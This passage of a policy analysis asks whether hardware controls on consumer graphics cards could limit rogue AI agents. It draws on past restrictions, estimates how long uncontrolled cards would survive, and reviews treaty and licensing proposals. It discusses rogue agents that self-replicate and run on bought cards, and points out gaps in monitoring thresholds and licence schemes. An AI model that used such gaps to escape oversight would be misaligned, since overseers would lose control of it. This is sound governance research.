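Silent chips are much easier to investigate in a registered data-center fleet. Consider 100,000 chips, about the number that NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers, and suppose that 0.5% are offline for repairs or other ordinary reasons. If a smuggler removes 2,400 chips, about 2,900 will be silent, 83% of them smuggled. Many of the smuggled chips will have gone silent at about the same time, and the register will list the same customer for all of them, so investigators will know whom to ask and which building to visit.

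## Learning from earlier restrictions that applied only to new products

A rule covering gaming cards would probably have to start with new ones, since owners can refuse an update that restricts the cards they already have. Companies and governments have tried similar restrictions before. NVIDIA slowed cryptocurrency mining on new gaming cards in 2021, the United States banned new large-capacity gun magazines in 1994, and Apple began locking stolen phones in 2013. Miners kept using old cards and criminals kept using old magazines, but phone theft fell in several cities. The phone lock may be a poor guide to gaming cards, because most phone thieves want to sell the phone, while a rogue agent would want to use its card.

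### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The cryptocurrency Ethereum used to reward people for mining, which meant using computers to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Gaming graphics cards were good at this. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. According to TechPowerUp, miners and scalpers bought about 700,000 then-current cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of the supply.

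NVIDIA wanted more of its cards to reach gamers. Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), the company's announcement, said that the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Miners could buy a separate line of processors with no display outputs. In May, Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, extended the limit to newly made cards of three older models, with the label "Lite Hash Rate". AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* lists the dates:

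| Card | First sold | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | None |
| RTX 3080 | September 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | December 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 | February 2021 | From launch, revised in mid-May 2021 |

The RTX 3090, the only model NVIDIA never limited, has 24 GB of memory and is now one of the old cards that would best suit a rogue agent.

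NVIDIA left older cards alone partly by choice. PC Gamer had expected the new driver to slow every card of the same generation, but its article *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the company said it wouldn't. The magazine thought this was fair, because mining was legal and some people had bought their cards for it, and suspected that slowing those cards could have caused legal trouble. There was also a technical reason, because according to AnandTech the limited cards came with new firmware that worked only with recent drivers, and the cards already sold didn't have it.

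Cards without the mining limit soon sold at a premium. TechSpot (2021) found that on eBay in August 2021, most limited RTX 3060 Ti cards cost about $850, while an unlimited one cost at least $1,250, or 47% more. By then the limit had partly failed, and a limited card could mine at 70% of full speed. An unlimited card was therefore 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast, so the difference in price was almost exactly proportional to the difference in mining speed. The premium on the RTX 3080 was smaller, at 20% to 29% or more.

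These prices cover only one month, but mining is the obvious explanation, since the two versions performed identically in games. TechRadar's *Super rare GeForce RTX 3080 GPUs are still being snapped up* describes miners using a collectors' edition that cost at least $2,300. They probably chose it because it predated the limit. Miners could also buy AMD cards. TechSpot found that the RX 5700 XT, a strong mining card, was selling used for twice its launch price.

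The limiter may still have helped gamers. The average RTX 3060 Ti price fell by 6% in August even though Ethereum's price had risen by about 60%, and TechSpot attributed the drop partly to the limited cards. But AMD had just released a competing card, so the limiter wasn't the only possible cause. Even NVIDIA couldn't measure the effect well. Its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reported that the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

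NVIDIA's limit on mining performance failed in stages. The first failure, in March 2021, was NVIDIA's own mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. A partial failure followed by August. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full failure to May 7, 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. The full failure affected most of the models with the limit, according to Cibean in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Ethereum ended mining that September.

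The premium appeared months before the limiter failed completely, so even if the limiter had been perfect, miners could still have bought cards without it. Once it failed, the limited cards added to that supply. In October 2022, a new NVIDIA driver removed the limit altogether. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency and measured a rise from 75 to 103 million guesses per second. With AI controls, the uncontrolled stock could likewise grow again if someone defeats the controls on newer cards or the manufacturer loses interest in them.

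### The US ban on large-capacity magazines

In 1994, Congress banned certain semiautomatic guns, which it called assault weapons, and magazines (the containers that feed cartridges into a gun) that could hold more than ten cartridges. The law exempted guns and magazines made before September 13 of that year, and owners could keep or sell them.

*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department, cites a gun-industry estimate that at least 25 million large magazines were available in the United States in 1995. The ban's exemption for magazines made before it took effect also covered those from abroad, so the supply kept growing. Importers brought in about 4.8 million from 1994 through 2000, most of them in 1999, and had permission to bring in 47.2 million. They had to certify that each magazine predated the ban,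 but officials had trouble checking this.

To see whether criminals were using fewer large magazines, Koper and colleagues examined records of guns that police recovered in Baltimore, Milwaukee and Anchorage, and guns sent to a crime laboratory in Louisville. Before the ban, 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime had large magazines. That share held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, and nearly a decade after the ban it still hadn't clearly fallen below its pre-ban level. The researchers thought the likely reason was the "immense stock" of exempt magazines. They concluded that the law's effects would come "only gradually" and might not be fully felt for several more years, especially if imports continued.

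This doesn't show that the ban had no effect. Large magazines had been spreading quickly before 1994, and Koper and colleagues accept that the ban might have slowed the increase. Their data also came from only four places, which weren't chosen at random. But a long delay would be likely, because offenders need few magazines in a year compared with the exempt stock. They used guns in about 342,000 murders, assaults and robberies in 2000. If 14% to 26% of these crimes involved a large magazine, and each required a different one, offenders would have needed 48,000 to 89,000 magazines, or 0.2% to 0.4% of the exempt stock.

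Higher prices did little to discourage criminals. In 1998, large handgun magazines still cost nearly 80% more than in 1993, although prices for rifle magazines had returned to roughly their old level. Magazines are cheap compared with guns. A TEC-9 magazine cost about $16.50 and the pistol, which was popular with criminals, cost $260. Doubling the magazine's price would have raised their combined price by only 6%.

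The same law seems to have worked better on the guns themselves. Americans owned about 1.5 million of the banned assault weapons in 1994, far fewer than the number of large magazines, and the weapons' share of gun crimes fell by between 17% and 72% across the six cities studied. Most of the decline was in pistols. Criminals' use of the rifles didn't clearly fall, partly because manufacturers sold legal versions that were almost identical. The size of the exempt stock and the availability of close substitutes probably both matter.

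Debate over the ban also enlarged the exempt stock. Advertised prices of the guns to be banned rose by 50% or more, and manufacturers increased production before the law took effect. A proposed law on gaming cards could cause a similar rush. Even without a rush, if the law's first requirements came a year after it was enacted, as the Chip Security Act proposes, about 40 million more uncontrolled cards would ship in the meantime.

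The magazine ban had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it expire in September 2004, three months after the study. A restriction that works slowly has to stay in force long enough to produce its benefits.

### Activation locks on smartphones

An activation lock ties a phone to its owner's account, so a thief who erases the phone can't set it up again. Apple introduced one in September 2013. According to Consumer Reports (2015), it became a default with the iPhone 6 a year later, and Minnesota and California passed laws requiring progress on anti-theft features by July 2015. Digital Trends reports that Apple, Samsung, Google and other companies agreed in 2014 to add kill switches by that month.

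Fortune (2015) reported that in the 12 months after Apple's change, thieves stole 40% fewer iPhones in San Francisco and 25% fewer in New York, while smartphone theft in London fell by half. The figures came from officials campaigning for mandatory kill switches, and theft could have been falling for other reasons. Commsrisk, summarizing a review by the *Wall Street Journal*, says crime fell in some cities but not in others. Consumer Reports surveys also found a national decline, but Fox News notes that a change in survey method might explain some of it.

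A comparison between brands is better evidence that the lock itself mattered. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) cites early figures in which robberies of Apple products fell by 19% in New York and 38% in San Francisco, while thefts of Samsung products increased. A general fall in crime wouldn't explain the difference. New York's attorney general concluded that criminals were targeting phones without kill switches, which means that some of the theft had shifted to other phones instead of stopping.

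Phones suited this kind of control well. People replace them every few years, so new models soon make up much of what thieves can steal. Locks can also deter theft before every phone has one. Suppose a working phone sells for $300 and a locked one for $50 in parts. If half of all phones have locks and a thief can't tell which, the average stolen phone is worth $175, over 40% less than if none had locks. A rogue agent shopping for a graphics card wouldn't face this uncertainty, because it could look up the model and manufacturing date.

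Apple delivered the lock in a software update, so it reached many phones that people already owned as well as new ones. Owners had a good reason to install it because it protected their property, which an operating licence on a gaming card would not do.

A 40% fall in theft is a success for a policy meant to reduce theft, but 60% of the thefts still happen. An equivalent result for AI controls would help limit the number of rogue copies but would clearly fail the strict standard.

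### How consumer cards compare

Four variables explain most of the difference between these cases.

| | Mining cards | Large magazines | Phones | Cards for a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of replacement | Slow | Very slow | Fast | Slow |
| Old units as substitutes | As good as new | As good as new | Good where the thief can identify them | As good as new for a model that fits |
| Effect of resale | Unlimited cards go to miners | Exempt magazines stay available | Locked phones lose value | Uncontrolled cards stay available |
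| Units a determined user needs | As many as are profitable | One or a few | A steady supply | One to about 60 |

**Speed of replacement.** A manufacturer can change its new products much faster than owners replace their old ones. In August 2021, only a few months after NVIDIA extended its mining limit, its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* reported that limited cards made up over 80% of its shipments of current-generation gaming GPUs. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Q2 Earnings On Booming Gaming Demand* quotes Jensen Huang as saying that month that only 20% of the company's installed base had RTX cards, almost three years after the first ones came out. That figure somewhat understates the speed of replacement, because NVIDIA had also kept selling cheaper cards without the RTX name. Still, gaming cards seem to be replaced more slowly than phones, and many remain in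 use for most of a decade.

**Old units as substitutes.** An old magazine holds as many rounds as it did when it was new, and an RTX 3080 without the mining limiter mined as fast in 2022 as in 2020. Cards used for AI are a harder case because they can become more useful with age. An RTX 3090 can run far better models today than any available in 2020, because developers keep improving the models that fit in its 24 GB of memory. It is slower than newer cards, but an agent can still use it to run a model that already works.

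**Resale.** The mining limit on new cards made old ones more valuable, whereas phone locks work by making stolen phones worthless. In August 2021, a gamer could have sold an unlimited RTX 3060 Ti for $1,250, bought a limited one for $850 and kept $400 before fees, with no loss of gaming performance. Trades like this move unrestricted cards from people who don't need them to people who do. AI controls might lead to fewer of these trades, because a gamer worried about a licence failing mid-game would have a reason to keep an old card, which would leave fewer for agents to buy.

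Imports could also matter less for graphics cards than for gun magazines. NVIDIA supplies most of the world's gaming cards, so a rule covering all the company's sales worldwide would keep other countries from becoming a source of new NVIDIA cards without controls. Used cards could still cross borders, and AMD's new cards would need the same controls.

Cryptocurrency miners wanted cards by the hundred thousand, so making each card less profitable could change how many they bought. But an agent that needs one card only has to find one seller. Even 10,000 agents with four cards each would need 40,000 cards, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the 5 to 10 million consumer cards with at least 24 GB of memory. That is close to the share of exempt gun magazines that could have been used in gun crimes in a year, and those magazines showed no sign of running out after a decade.

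Higher prices might slow a poor agent more than they slowed criminals buying magazines, because the card is the agent's main expense. At $200 a week, an agent would need 25 weeks to earn the price of a $5,000 card, ignoring its other costs. A 47% premium would make that 37 weeks, so the agent could add copies only about two-thirds as fast. But the mining premium arose because very many miners wanted the same cards. A few thousand agents probably wouldn't raise prices much on their own, so old cards could stay cheap unless many gamers also wanted to avoid the controls.

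## Calculating how long the uncontrolled cards would last

If every new graphics card had working controls from today, roughly 11 to 54 million uncontrolled cards would still exist in ten years, and some could last for decades. Because AI software keeps getting more efficient, the remaining cards together could do more AI work in five years than all of them can now, even if half or more were gone. These figures are a best case for the controls, since no pending rule would require them on gaming cards.

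### A formula for the remaining cards

If the same share of cards disappears every year, then

cards left after t years = starting stock × (1 − r)^t

where r is the yearly retirement rate. A convenient starting stock is 193 million. Peddie forecast that number for 2030, and it also falls within the earlier estimate of 160 to 280 million cards working today.

Market data give one estimate of r. If the installed base stays the same size, as many cards must leave it each year as enter it. Manufacturers shipped about 47 million boards in the four quarters to September 2026, so

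r ≈ 47 million ÷ 193 million ≈ 24%

or about a quarter, which means that the average card lasts four years.

Other reasonable inputs give different rates. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market 8.8 billion in Q3’25*, expected a base of only 152 million by 2029. Dividing the 44.8 million boards shipped in 2025 by that base gives 29%. Dividing the 33.6 million that Peddie now forecasts for 2028 by 193 million gives 17%. The base may also be growing. If it gained 10 million cards a year, only 37 million of the 47 million new ones would replace old cards, and the rate would be 19%.

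"Retired" here means only that a card has left a market researcher's count. Many such cards still work, and an agent could buy them.

### Evidence that cards last longer

The January 2026 Steam survey provides a rough check. NVIDIA mainly sold its GTX 10 series from mid-2016 to late 2018, so most of those cards were between 7.5 and 9.5 years old by then. In a steady market, cards of that age should make up

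(1 − r)^7.5 − (1 − r)^9.5

of all the cards in use. That is 5% if a quarter retire each year and 9% if 12% do. The survey found GTX 10 GPUs in 5.3% of machines, which could be up to 8% of desktop cards once notebooks and integrated graphics are taken out. Those two shares correspond to retirement rates of about 24% and 16%.

The true rate of loss is probably lower. The calculation assumes that every card sold in those years belonged to the GTX 10 series, although AMD was selling cards too. If the series started out smaller, a larger fraction of it must have survived to reach the same share. Steam's figures also leave out working cards that nobody uses for games.

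Jensen Huang said in 2021 that only 20% of NVIDIA's installed base had RTX cards, almost three years after the first ones came out. This figure is harder to interpret because the retirement rate it implies depends on what share of the cards NVIDIA sold in that time were RTX models. If two-thirds were, owners were retiring about 11% of the base each year. If only a third were, the rate was about 26%.

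More recently, Peddie said in *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* that customers who would normally be replacing their cards were "holding off". There seems to be little public data on how often old cards fail, so any slower rate is partly a guess. A rate of 12% a year, which gives an average life of just over eight years, is reasonable for cards that still work, wherever they are.

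| Years after controls begin | Cards left at 25% a year | Cards left at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193 million | 193 million |
| 5 | 46 million | 102 million |
| 10 | 11 million | 54 million |
| 20 | 0.6 million | 15 million |
| Time until fewer than 10,000 remain | About 34 years | About 77 years |

Even 10,000 cards could run 2,500 copies of an agent that needs four cards, if agents could get all of them. Meeting the strict standard, under which no agent can run on bought cards, would take even longer. The formula's estimate doesn't fall below one card for 66 years at the faster rate or 149 years at the slower one.

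Most of these cards have too little memory to run a fairly large model. If the 5 to 10 million cards with at least 24 GB retire at the same rates, about 280,000 to 560,000 would remain after ten years at 25% a year, and 1.4 to 2.8 million at 12%. If agents could get 1% of the remaining cards and needed four per copy, they could run at most 700 to 1,400 copies at the 25% rate and 3,500 to 7,000 at the 12% rate. Under the same assumptions, they could run at most 12,500 to 25,000 copies today.

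### Why a constant rate is only an illustration

Graphics cards wear out with age. Fans seize, solder joints crack after years of heating and cooling, and eventually nobody makes the spare parts. But the formula uses a constant rate, which gives a ten-year-old card the same chance of surviving another year as a new one. Its very long tail is therefore its least believable part, and a date 77 years away is a poor basis for planning.

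Suppose instead that 12% of the cards go out of use in the first year, 14% of the remainder in the second, and the rate keeps rising by two percentage points a year. About 18 million would remain after ten years, a third as many as at a constant 12%, and fewer than 10,000 after 23 years. At the opposite extreme, if every card lasted exactly eight years, the last uncontrolled one would fail eight years after controls began. The real curve is probably somewhere between these, with most cards gone within 15 years and a small number kept working by repairs.

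The controls could also slow the loss of uncontrolled cards. If buyers paid extra for old cards, as miners did for cards without mining limits, more owners would repair broken cards or sell unused ones instead of throwing them away. A rogue agent that depended on its cards would have an even stronger reason to maintain them and could buy spares, so its cards could easily outlast the average.

Cards with 24 GB or more are mostly newer and more expensive than the rest, so they probably retire more slowly at first. Their results may therefore be too low over the next few years, even if the retirement rate is right for the stock as a whole.

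### What a year of delay adds

At the current pace, each year before controls begin adds another 47 million uncontrolled cards. If the base is steady, the same number of old cards go out of use, so the starting stock is still 193 million when controls begin. A one-year delay therefore moves the whole curve a year later. On any date after controls begin, there are 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as many uncontrolled cards as there would have been without the delay, which is 33% more at the faster retirement rate and 14% more at the slower one.

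| Controls begin | Left in December 2036 at 25% a year | Left in December 2036 at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 11 million | 54 million |
| December 2027 | 14 million | 61 million |
| December 2029 | 26 million | 79 million |

A one-year delay adds 3.6 million cards to the 2036 total at the faster retirement rate and 7.3 million at the slower one, though the percentage increase is smaller at the slower rate.

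Delay matters especially for the cards that would suit an agent best. The RTX 5090 alone added roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million cards with 32 GB in its first year on sale. At a 12% rate, only 0.6 to 1.2 million of the existing large cards would retire in a year, so the stock of large cards is probably still growing.

Off-switch circuits would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop. Even at the lower rate of 33.6 million cards a year that Peddie forecasts for 2028, another 50 to 134 million uncontrolled cards would ship before the first protected one. A simpler control that starts earlier could leave fewer uncontrolled cards in the long run than a better one that arrives years later, provided that agents can't remove it.

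### How the memory shortage affects replacement

The 2026 memory shortage affects both the number of new cards and how long old ones last. AI data centers have taken a growing share of the world's memory output, so graphics card makers must pay more for the rest. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* put the price of an RTX 5090 at over $4,000 around the time NVIDIA reported its results for the quarter to April 2026. The price reached about $5,000 by September.

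High prices haven't consistently reduced sales. Early in the year, Peddie expected the market to shrink by almost 10% in 2026, but shipments in the first three quarters were about 7% higher than a year before, at 35.5 million against 33.3 million. Peddie reported that sales of high-end cards jumped in the second quarter as prices rose, and suspected that people were buying before prices rose further. That rush probably added to the stock of cards with a lot of memory. The fall in the third quarter may be the start of the decline he expected, since people who have just bought a card don't need another.

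If shipments keep falling, fewer uncontrolled cards will enter the stock before any controls begin. A steady fall from 44.8 million boards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028 would mean about 23 million fewer over three years than if shipments stayed at the 2025 level. Shipments in 2026 have been higher than this steady fall implies, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

The shortage also gives owners a reason to keep their old cards. Peddie notes that someone upgrading a whole PC now pays more for ordinary memory as well as for the card. If annual shipments fell to 33.6 million and the base stayed at 193 million, the retirement rate would have to drop from 24% to 17%. After ten years, 30 million old cards would then remain instead of 12 million. A shortage that started after controls took effect would be worse, because it would slow the arrival of controlled cards without removing any uncontrolled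 ones.

When owners hold on to their cards, fewer are for sale, so an agent with little money would face higher prices in the short run, even though more old cards would survive for it to buy later.

Memory per card could stall too. It has grown with each generation, and entry-level cards now have as much as only more expensive ones used to. Peddie thinks manufacturers may hold it steady for longer while memory is expensive. Fewer new cards would then reach 24 GB, but new cards would also take longer to surpass the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 in memory, so owners of those two cards would have less reason to replace them.

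### More work from the same card

Counting cards leaves out improvements in software. Suppose that the amount of AI work of a given quality that one card can do in a day grows by a factor g each year, because smaller or faster models reach the same standard. The capacity of the whole stock is then

capacity after t years = starting capacity × [g × (1 − r)]^t

The effective computing power of the uncontrolled cards rises as long as g × (1 − r) is more than 1, where g is the factor by which software efficiency grows and r is the share of cards retired over the same period. At a 25% retirement rate, g has to be above 1.33, and at 12% it has to be above 1.14, so modest software progress is enough to outweigh the loss of cards.

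A recent estimate is much higher than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest price of reaching each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for math problems and 7- to 10-fold for games.

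Using 13 as the value of g would be a mistake, because the price of running a model also falls for reasons that don't let an old card, such as an RTX 3090, do more work. Companies buy better chips, and competition lowers prices further. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on their essay, added that investors may be paying for some of the low prices by covering AI companies' losses.

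*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall in the price of running open-weight models to software, and about a 1.3-fold fall to hardware. Together they would cut prices roughly fourfold a year, close to the 4.7-fold rate Roodman and Bye found after two years, when most of the early premium should have disappeared. The match could be a coincidence, but a g of about 3 is much easier to defend than one of 13.

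The estimate is still uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the result for graduate-level science questions, a 3.22-fold software improvement with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. According to the paper, this figure comes from few tests and a small set of open models over a short period. Results can also differ greatly between similar tests. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one math benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

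*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a reason for more caution. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the quality-adjusted price of AI roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token. Even if newer models let a card produce tokens faster, it won't finish many more tasks if each one takes several times as many tokens.

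But a card's owner can keep the old model if a new one is too slow, so g shouldn't fall below 1 while the card and its software work. The table shows how capacity would change over five years, with 1 as the starting level.

| Yearly growth in work per card (g) | Capacity after 5 years at 25% a year | Capacity after 5 years at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no improvement | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1.54, the low estimate | 2.1 | 4.6 |
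| 3.22, the central estimate | 82 | 183 |

Total capacity grows even under the low estimate. The old cards would become dozens of times more productive under the central estimate, but that assumes the current pace continues for five years on the same hardware.

Estimates of progress in training are higher still, but they don't apply here because an agent running a finished model mostly doesn't benefit directly from reductions in training computation. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation, a 33-fold reduction. But it still had 60% as many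 parameters, so a card that reads every weight for each token would run it only about 1.7 times as fast as the larger model.

### Limits from memory and old software

Software progress helps data centers more than cards with little memory. A sparse model such as Amazon's Ergo needs far less computation than a model of the same size that uses all its weights, but it takes just as many cards to hold. Some of the threefold improvement measured from prices may come from such models, and the owner of a single 24 GB card benefits little from that part.

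In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expected any AI capability that exists today to become very cheap soon if the trends continue. A capability could become that cheap in data centers without ever fitting on one old card. A model with 27 billion parameters can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, though nobody knows the limit. Small models have kept improving, but each further gain could be harder to get from the same number of parameters.

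NVIDIA will probably stop updating drivers for the RTX 3090 around 2029 and for the RTX 4090 around 2031. Progress on old cards will also slow once their updates stop, because new methods will increasingly need drivers or chip features that the cards lack. This is a weaker limit than memory, since an agent that is good at writing software could adapt some new programs to the old cards.

A short burst of progress would still have a lasting effect. If the amount of work each card can do tripled in each of the next two years and then stopped growing, each card could do nine times as much as today. The total capacity of the old stock would then stay above its current level for almost eight years if 25% of the cards were retired each year, and for 17 years if 12% were.

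### Growing capacity and a shrinking share

Meanwhile, the rest of the world is adding computing power much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity for running agents had grown even more, by 4.6-fold, when measured by how well the chips handle that work. The old cards' share of the total changes each year by a factor of

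(1 − r) ÷ 2.6

The formula leaves out software progress because such progress lets data-center chips do more work too. If uncontrolled consumer cards make up 10% of the world total today, which is probably too high, their share would be between 0.02% and 0.04% in five years. Growth may not stay that fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Even if total capacity only doubled each year, the share would fall below 0.2% in five years.

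So the old cards could do over 100 times as much work in five years and still become almost irrelevant as a share of computing power. Which of these matters depends on what an agent is trying to do. If one card now takes 100 days to find a flaw in an old router model that its maker no longer updates, it would take about ten hours after five years of software improvements that tripled the card's output each year. More data centers elsewhere wouldn't make the flaw harder to find. They would protect the routers' owners only if somebody used them to find the flaw first and got the owners to replace their routers.

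An agent that has to earn money to keep running is in a different position, because it competes with everyone else's computers. Suppose it makes $200 a week from work whose market price falls 4.7-fold a year, while better software lets its card do 3.22 times as much work each year. Its income would fall to about $137 a week after one year and $30 after five. If the price fell 13-fold a year instead, the agent would earn about $12 a week after two years, less than the $14 of electricity that an RTX 5090 uses in a week at full load. The agent could avoid part of this decline by switching to better models that fit on the same card and selling more valuable work, but the card's memory would eventually limit these improvements.

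## Choosing measures beyond controls on new data-center chips

Governments could extend controls to new gaming cards, track or buy up the old ones, or concentrate on stopping AI agents from escaping and doing damage. Controls on new cards would take years to make much difference. Buying up the largest old cards would cost roughly $9 billion to $50 billion and still miss many cards. Securing model weights involves far fewer owners, but it is too late for models that companies have already published.

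### The argument for exempting gaming cards

Researchers who design AI treaties often leave consumer cards out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such treaties, excludes them and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break one. Aarne and Petrie explain why an exemption might be safe. They considered registering powerful consumer cards or ending their sale to the public, but concluded that governments could probably exempt them. Their reasoning is roughly this:

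1. A state or large company that stockpiled consumer cards would get caught. Intelligence agencies would notice, and distributors could document who had bought a random sample of their cards.
2. Smaller malicious users could still get a few cards, but they would probably lack the weights of powerful models.
3. If those users proved dangerous anyway, recalling the cards already sold would be impractical.
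4. Limits on new cards would therefore achieve little, and governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, with help from AI.

Controls on new data-center chips make sense if the main danger is a secret project to train a powerful model, which takes a huge number of chips. They work less well against a rogue agent.

Aarne and Petrie cite IAPS's 2024 study *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* to support their view that there are too few consumer cards to matter, but its findings are less reassuring. The study simulated a well-funded Chinese stockpiling effort and found that it could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, though not to keep up with the best models. Better enforcement could reduce the total by about two-thirds.

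Even thousands of rogue agents would need only a tiny share of each year's new boards, spread over thousands of places, so a rogue agent wouldn't need a stockpile.

The point about weights is even weaker, because an agent running on its own hardware must already have its weights. Aarne and Petrie themselves note that compromising one device may be enough to get a powerful model out of a protected system. No one needs to steal published models, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models small enough to run on one gaming card copied themselves to other machines.

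Aarne and Petrie are right that nobody could recall the cards already sold, but this matters less each year as owners retire them. At the retirement rates used earlier, 72% to 94% of today's large cards would be gone in ten years. Limits on new cards would therefore achieve little if dangerous agents appeared in 2028, but a good deal more if they appeared in 2040.

### Putting controls in new gaming cards

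Some supporters of a strict AI treaty think that governments could restrict the most powerful gaming cards without imposing too great a burden, but that restricting ordinary laptops would be far too burdensome. The numbers support this for now, since cards with at least 24 GB of memory make up only about 3% of desktop cards and most gamers wouldn't notice the restriction. It would mainly affect video makers, researchers and people who run AI at home.

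If small models kept improving, governments would face pressure to lower the limit from 24 GB to 16 GB, which would raise the share to between 14% and 20%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if AI research continued at its usual pace. They consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and doubt that anyone could do it. They propose restricting the research instead, which would be a much bigger step than regulating graphics cards.

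Controls also differ in how well they would stop a rogue agent. A location check would rarely catch one, and a licence would stop one only if the issuer knew which card to refuse. A list of approved models would work better, because the card would run only those models and so would block the agent's own weights. Aarne and Petrie mention such a list as one possible rule for AI chips, but they also suggest always allowing any computation on small groups of chips with slow network links, up to roughly the computing power that malicious users could get from consumer cards anyway. With that exception, an agent could run on a few controlled cards without breaking a rule.

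One cheaper suggestion is to make most consumer cards more like game consoles, which make it hard to run software that the manufacturer hasn't approved. A small tax on general-purpose cards, or on cards with fast networking, could encourage this. The approach needs no location checks or register of owners, and most people who buy a card for games would lose little.

It has three weaknesses as a defense against rogue agents. A small tax wouldn't deter a buyer who wanted a general-purpose card. Slower networking would hardly affect a model that fits on one or two cards. And the card would have to enforce the limits by itself, because a console maker controls the whole machine, whereas the owner of a gaming PC chooses its operating system and drivers. NVIDIA's mining limiter, a much simpler restriction of this kind, lasted 14 months. Console-like cards could still reduce the number of suitable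 cards for sale, which would help limit the number of copies.

Controls on personal computers also have drawbacks that data-center controls mostly avoid. Licensing each card would require the issuer to keep records on millions of people's machines. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement functions only on specialized AI chips, not on the devices that people use to communicate. A gaming PC is often its owner's main computer, which makes it one of the devices they would exempt.

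A faulty off-switch could do a lot of damage. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, an online discussion, gives the example of a chip that mistakes a cooling failure for an attack and destroys itself. An attacker could exploit this by causing the failure on purpose. The discussion also raises the question of whether building 10,000 units would be acceptable if testing caught only 90% of the important bugs. Manufacturers ship far more graphics boards than that, over 40 million a year. Embedded enforcement is also among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses.

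Licences would also let governments disable privately owned computers, and Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could do this to people it disliked. They suggest letting any of several major states issue a valid licence, so that all of them would have to agree to disable a card. This would protect dissidents, but it would also let a rogue agent keep running if just one state issued it a licence.

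Finally, some manufacturers could stay outside the scheme. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple would all have to take part. IAPS expected Chinese companies to produce AI chips that are about as fast as high-end gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism can stop a country with its own chip industry from leaving the controls out of its chips.

### Registering old cards and watching sales

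Governments could instead leave existing consumer GPUs unaltered and try to find out who has them. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to work well for data-center chips, because a fairly small number of companies own most of them and already keep records for export rules. Households that own consumer GPUs don't keep such records.

The timetable in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shows how much harder it is to register smaller clusters of chips. Governments would register clusters equivalent to 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, 1,000 by day 10, 100 by day 100, and 16 within two years, while the entry for a single H100 is "Never".

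The treaty would require monitoring only for groups of chips with more processing power or memory than 16 H100s. In the performance measure that US export rules use, 16 H100s score 253,184 and an RTX 5090 scores about 6,700:

253,184 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 37.8

An owner could therefore keep 37 RTX 5090s together without monitoring. Their 1,184 GB of memory would also be under the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. The 37 cards are about twice the 18 needed to hold the weights of Amazon's Ergo, but fewer than the 44 needed for Kimi K3. The limit is sensible for preventing training. A group of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the size of training run that the treaty prohibits, but running a finished model takes far less computation.

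Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale but decided against it, partly because they expected few chips to remain outside clusters. That expectation is plausible for H100s, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025, but not for gaming cards.

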